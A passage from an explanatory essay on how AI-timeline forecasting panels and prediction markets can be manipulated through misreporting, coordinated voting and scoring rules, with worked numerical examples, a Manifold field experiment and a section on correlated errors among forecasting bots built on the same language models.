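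The AI Impacts survey offers no reward for accuracy, so a respondent loses nothing by misreporting, but the survey's size limits the effect. If all 2,778 researchers answered a question and the linear pool weighted them equally, one of them could change the result by at most 0.036 percentage points, and a hundred working together could change it by at most 3.6 points.

Samotsvety's small panel is much easier to move. If the member who gave 44% for AGI by 2050 had reported one in a million instead, the group's geometric-mean pool would have fallen from 63% to 24%. The group's 2022 procedure, which discarded the highest and lowest forecasts, would have given 64% with either report. If LEAP used an equally weighted geometric mean and its pool were 60%, one of its 339 experts could lower it only to about 59% by switching from 60% to one in a million. But a report of exactly 0% would bring either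 geometric mean to zero.

A forecaster in one pool can also influence a second pool that includes the first pool's forecast. Epoch AI gave Samotsvety's forecast 40% of the weight in its own pool, so each of Samotsvety's eight members had about 5%. The 738 respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey shared 8%. With Epoch's published figures for 2050, the same one-in-a-million report from one Samotsvety member would have lowered Epoch's pooled forecast from 57% to about 40%. Samotsvety had updated its forecasts at Epoch's request, so its members knew Epoch would use them, but nothing suggests that any of them misreported.

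Epoch's staff had less influence on the result than a forecaster could have had, because they could only reweight existing forecasts, while a forecaster could submit a number far outside the range of the existing ones. If one of the eight staff members had put all their weight on the AI Impacts survey, which had the lowest forecast for 2050, the pooled forecast would have fallen only to about 55%.

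### Milestones that resolve late, or that the panel resolves

Some LEAP questions resolved as early as the end of 2025, while others run to 2040 or later. The mathematics question takes about 15 years to resolve, which is long enough to halve the sceptic's expected penalty at the discount rate used earlier. Samotsvety and Epoch both published forecasts for 2100, and few of the forecasters will be alive when those can be scored.

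Murphy and colleagues hope that accuracy on questions that resolve soon will identify the people to trust on distant ones. This is sensible if forecasters are honest, although skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasts for 2040. A member with an agenda could build a good record by forecasting honestly on the short-term questions and then misreport on the distant ones. The organiser would give more weight to the misleading forecasts as a result.

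A separate weakness arises when the panel's later opinions determine the outcome. One LEAP question asks what percentage of panelists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Experts' average forecasts were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid". If another question lacks reliable data, LEAP plans to ask panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked in 2026 when most panelists would agree that AGI exists.

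A coalition can influence both the forecast and the outcome of such a question. Suppose 34 of the 339 experts agree to choose "rapid" in 2030 whatever happens, and 23% of them would have chosen it anyway. If all experts vote with equal weight, the agreement raises the final percentage by almost eight points. Members can raise their forecasts by the same amount now and score well for predicting their own votes. Proper scores encourage honesty only if forecasters can't affect the outcome, so they don't prevent this.

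Some organisers avoid waiting for an outcome by scoring experts on how well they predict other forecasters. Under reciprocal scoring, for example, an organiser can divide people into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to think carefully and reach the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. LEAP lists reciprocal scoring as an option for later surveys, but its first three waves did not use such measures to resolve questions.

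They can also do well by agreeing on a number. Suppose two groups of five would each have a median of 20%, and everyone correctly predicts this, so all ten have zero error. Then suppose three members of each group agree to report 60%. Both medians become 60%. The six still have zero error, while the four who report 20% have a squared error of 0.16 each, so reciprocal scoring penalizes only the experts who didn't join the agreement. Under the logarithmic score, an expert who believed 20% would expect to lose 0.33 by reporting 60%.

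A published forecast could have a similar effect without any agreement among forecasters. If last year's median was 60% and everyone expects others to stay near it, each forecaster has a reason to report 60% again, even after changing their mind. An organiser can make this less likely by withholding earlier results, but a panel that exists to inform the public needs to publish them.

Organisers may also use agreement between forecasters to decide whom to trust. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions won't resolve for years, including measures that compare people's forecasts with one another. In the panel of five, the geometric-mean pool is 22.8%. The sceptic's honest forecast is about 18 percentage points away from it and the optimist's about 47. If both report 25.9% instead, each is about three points away. An organiser who rewarded closeness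 to the pool would increase their weights, even though their coordination gave her no new information about AI.

### A field experiment on prediction markets

Nobody is known to have manipulated an AI forecasting panel. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a coalition can submit slightly different numbers and leave little trace. The best field evidence on manipulation comes from prediction markets.

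In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi describe an experiment on 817 markets on the site Manifold, 103 of which concerned AI. For each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or do nothing. Because the direction was random, their trades carried no information about the event. The trades immediately widened the gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets by about ten points.

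| Time after the trades | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders had thus removed only 44% of the effect after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2. Traders couldn't convert their winnings back to dollars, but they could donate them to charity. In a follow-up on 110 markets where traders could withdraw winnings as cash, the researchers moved prices up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. After six days, the difference between the raised and lowered prices had fallen from eight points to 4.6.

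In markets with an above-median number of traders, a third of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. When Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, 47% disappeared, compared with 23% when it didn't, although this difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected a difference because an outside forecast gives traders less reason to infer the right probability from the market price.

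If that explanation is correct, manipulating a Metaculus forecast could also weaken the correction of related markets. In the same paper's simulations, traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs eventually undid 40% of an artificial price change. Traders undid 16% when they gave the price 80% of the weight in their beliefs and their own prior opinions 20%, and none when they adopted the price as their belief. Forecasters who see and copy a panel's running median could preserve a distortion in much the same way.

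A market price, unlike a pooled forecast, depends on who trades, in what order and with how much money, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a coalition could move LEAP or Samotsvety. It also doesn't show how often people try to manipulate AI markets, because the researchers made the disruptive trades themselves.

Its results also may not apply to distant AI questions. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets resolving after 2025 from the main experiment, partly because they thought very long-running markets might be easier to manipulate. They didn't report whether AI markets recovered more slowly than others. They also made only one trade in each market, and suggest that repeated trading might do more damage.

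### Agreement without coordination

Forecasters can make the same mistake without agreeing to, because an error in a shared source can bias everyone who relies on it. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. But discussion can also correct individual mistakes, so similar forecasts don't necessarily mean there is a problem.

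A group's membership can affect its forecast as much as its discussions can. In 2022, Samotsvety's 11 forecasters gave a pooled probability of 25% to a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented the development of sufficiently advanced AI. The organiser also calculated a figure of 14% for the five who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort, and many of its members take AI risk seriously. The difference could reflect knowledge, shared assumptions or chance in so small a group, and it could have arisen without anyone misreporting.

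Epoch's review combined sources that also overlap. One of its five inputs was Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast, which updates her own model of AI timelines. Another was Holden Karnofsky's forecast, which draws on several of the models Epoch reviewed. Readers who combine published forecasts can easily count the same judgement more than once. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* still lists Samotsvety's 2023 forecast and notes that one of the group's leaders later contributed to another forecast.

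Automated forecasters could have this problem on a larger scale. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, concludes that a forecasting bot's performance depends most on the language model behind it. In an autumn 2025 tournament, the best additional software improved scores by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Bot makers therefore have good reason to choose the same leading models, whose training may give their bots many of the same mistaken beliefs.

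The effect on a pool depends on how closely the errors match. If k forecasters' log odds have errors of equal variance, and ρ is the correlation between any two of those errors, the variance of the error in their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of one forecaster. With ten bots and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.82, so averaging all ten reduces the variance by only 18%. Ten independent forecasters would reduce it by 90%. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption for illustration, not a measured figure for current bots.

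Suppose five bots built on one model join the panel of five, and each honestly reports 60%. With equal weights, they raise the geometric-mean pool from 22.8% to 40%. The bots add almost no independent information, so the organiser could count them as a single forecaster, which would give a pool of 28%. Changing the payment rule wouldn't help, since the bots already report honestly. They also have no surplus to collect, because their forecasts are identical.

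The owner of several bots whose forecasts differ can profit by submitting the pooled forecast for each bot. Suppose three bots give 50%, 60% and 70%, and each entry receives $100 per unit of logarithmic score. If the owner files their geometric-mean pool of 60.3% for all three, the owner earns about $4 more than by filing the separate forecasts, whatever the outcome. Over 300 similar questions, the gain would be nearly $1,300. Many developers already average several runs of a model before filing a forecast because this improves accuracy, so an organiser who sees three identical reports can't tell whether the owner wanted a better forecast or a larger payment. The organiser can limit the gain by accepting only one paid entry from each owner.
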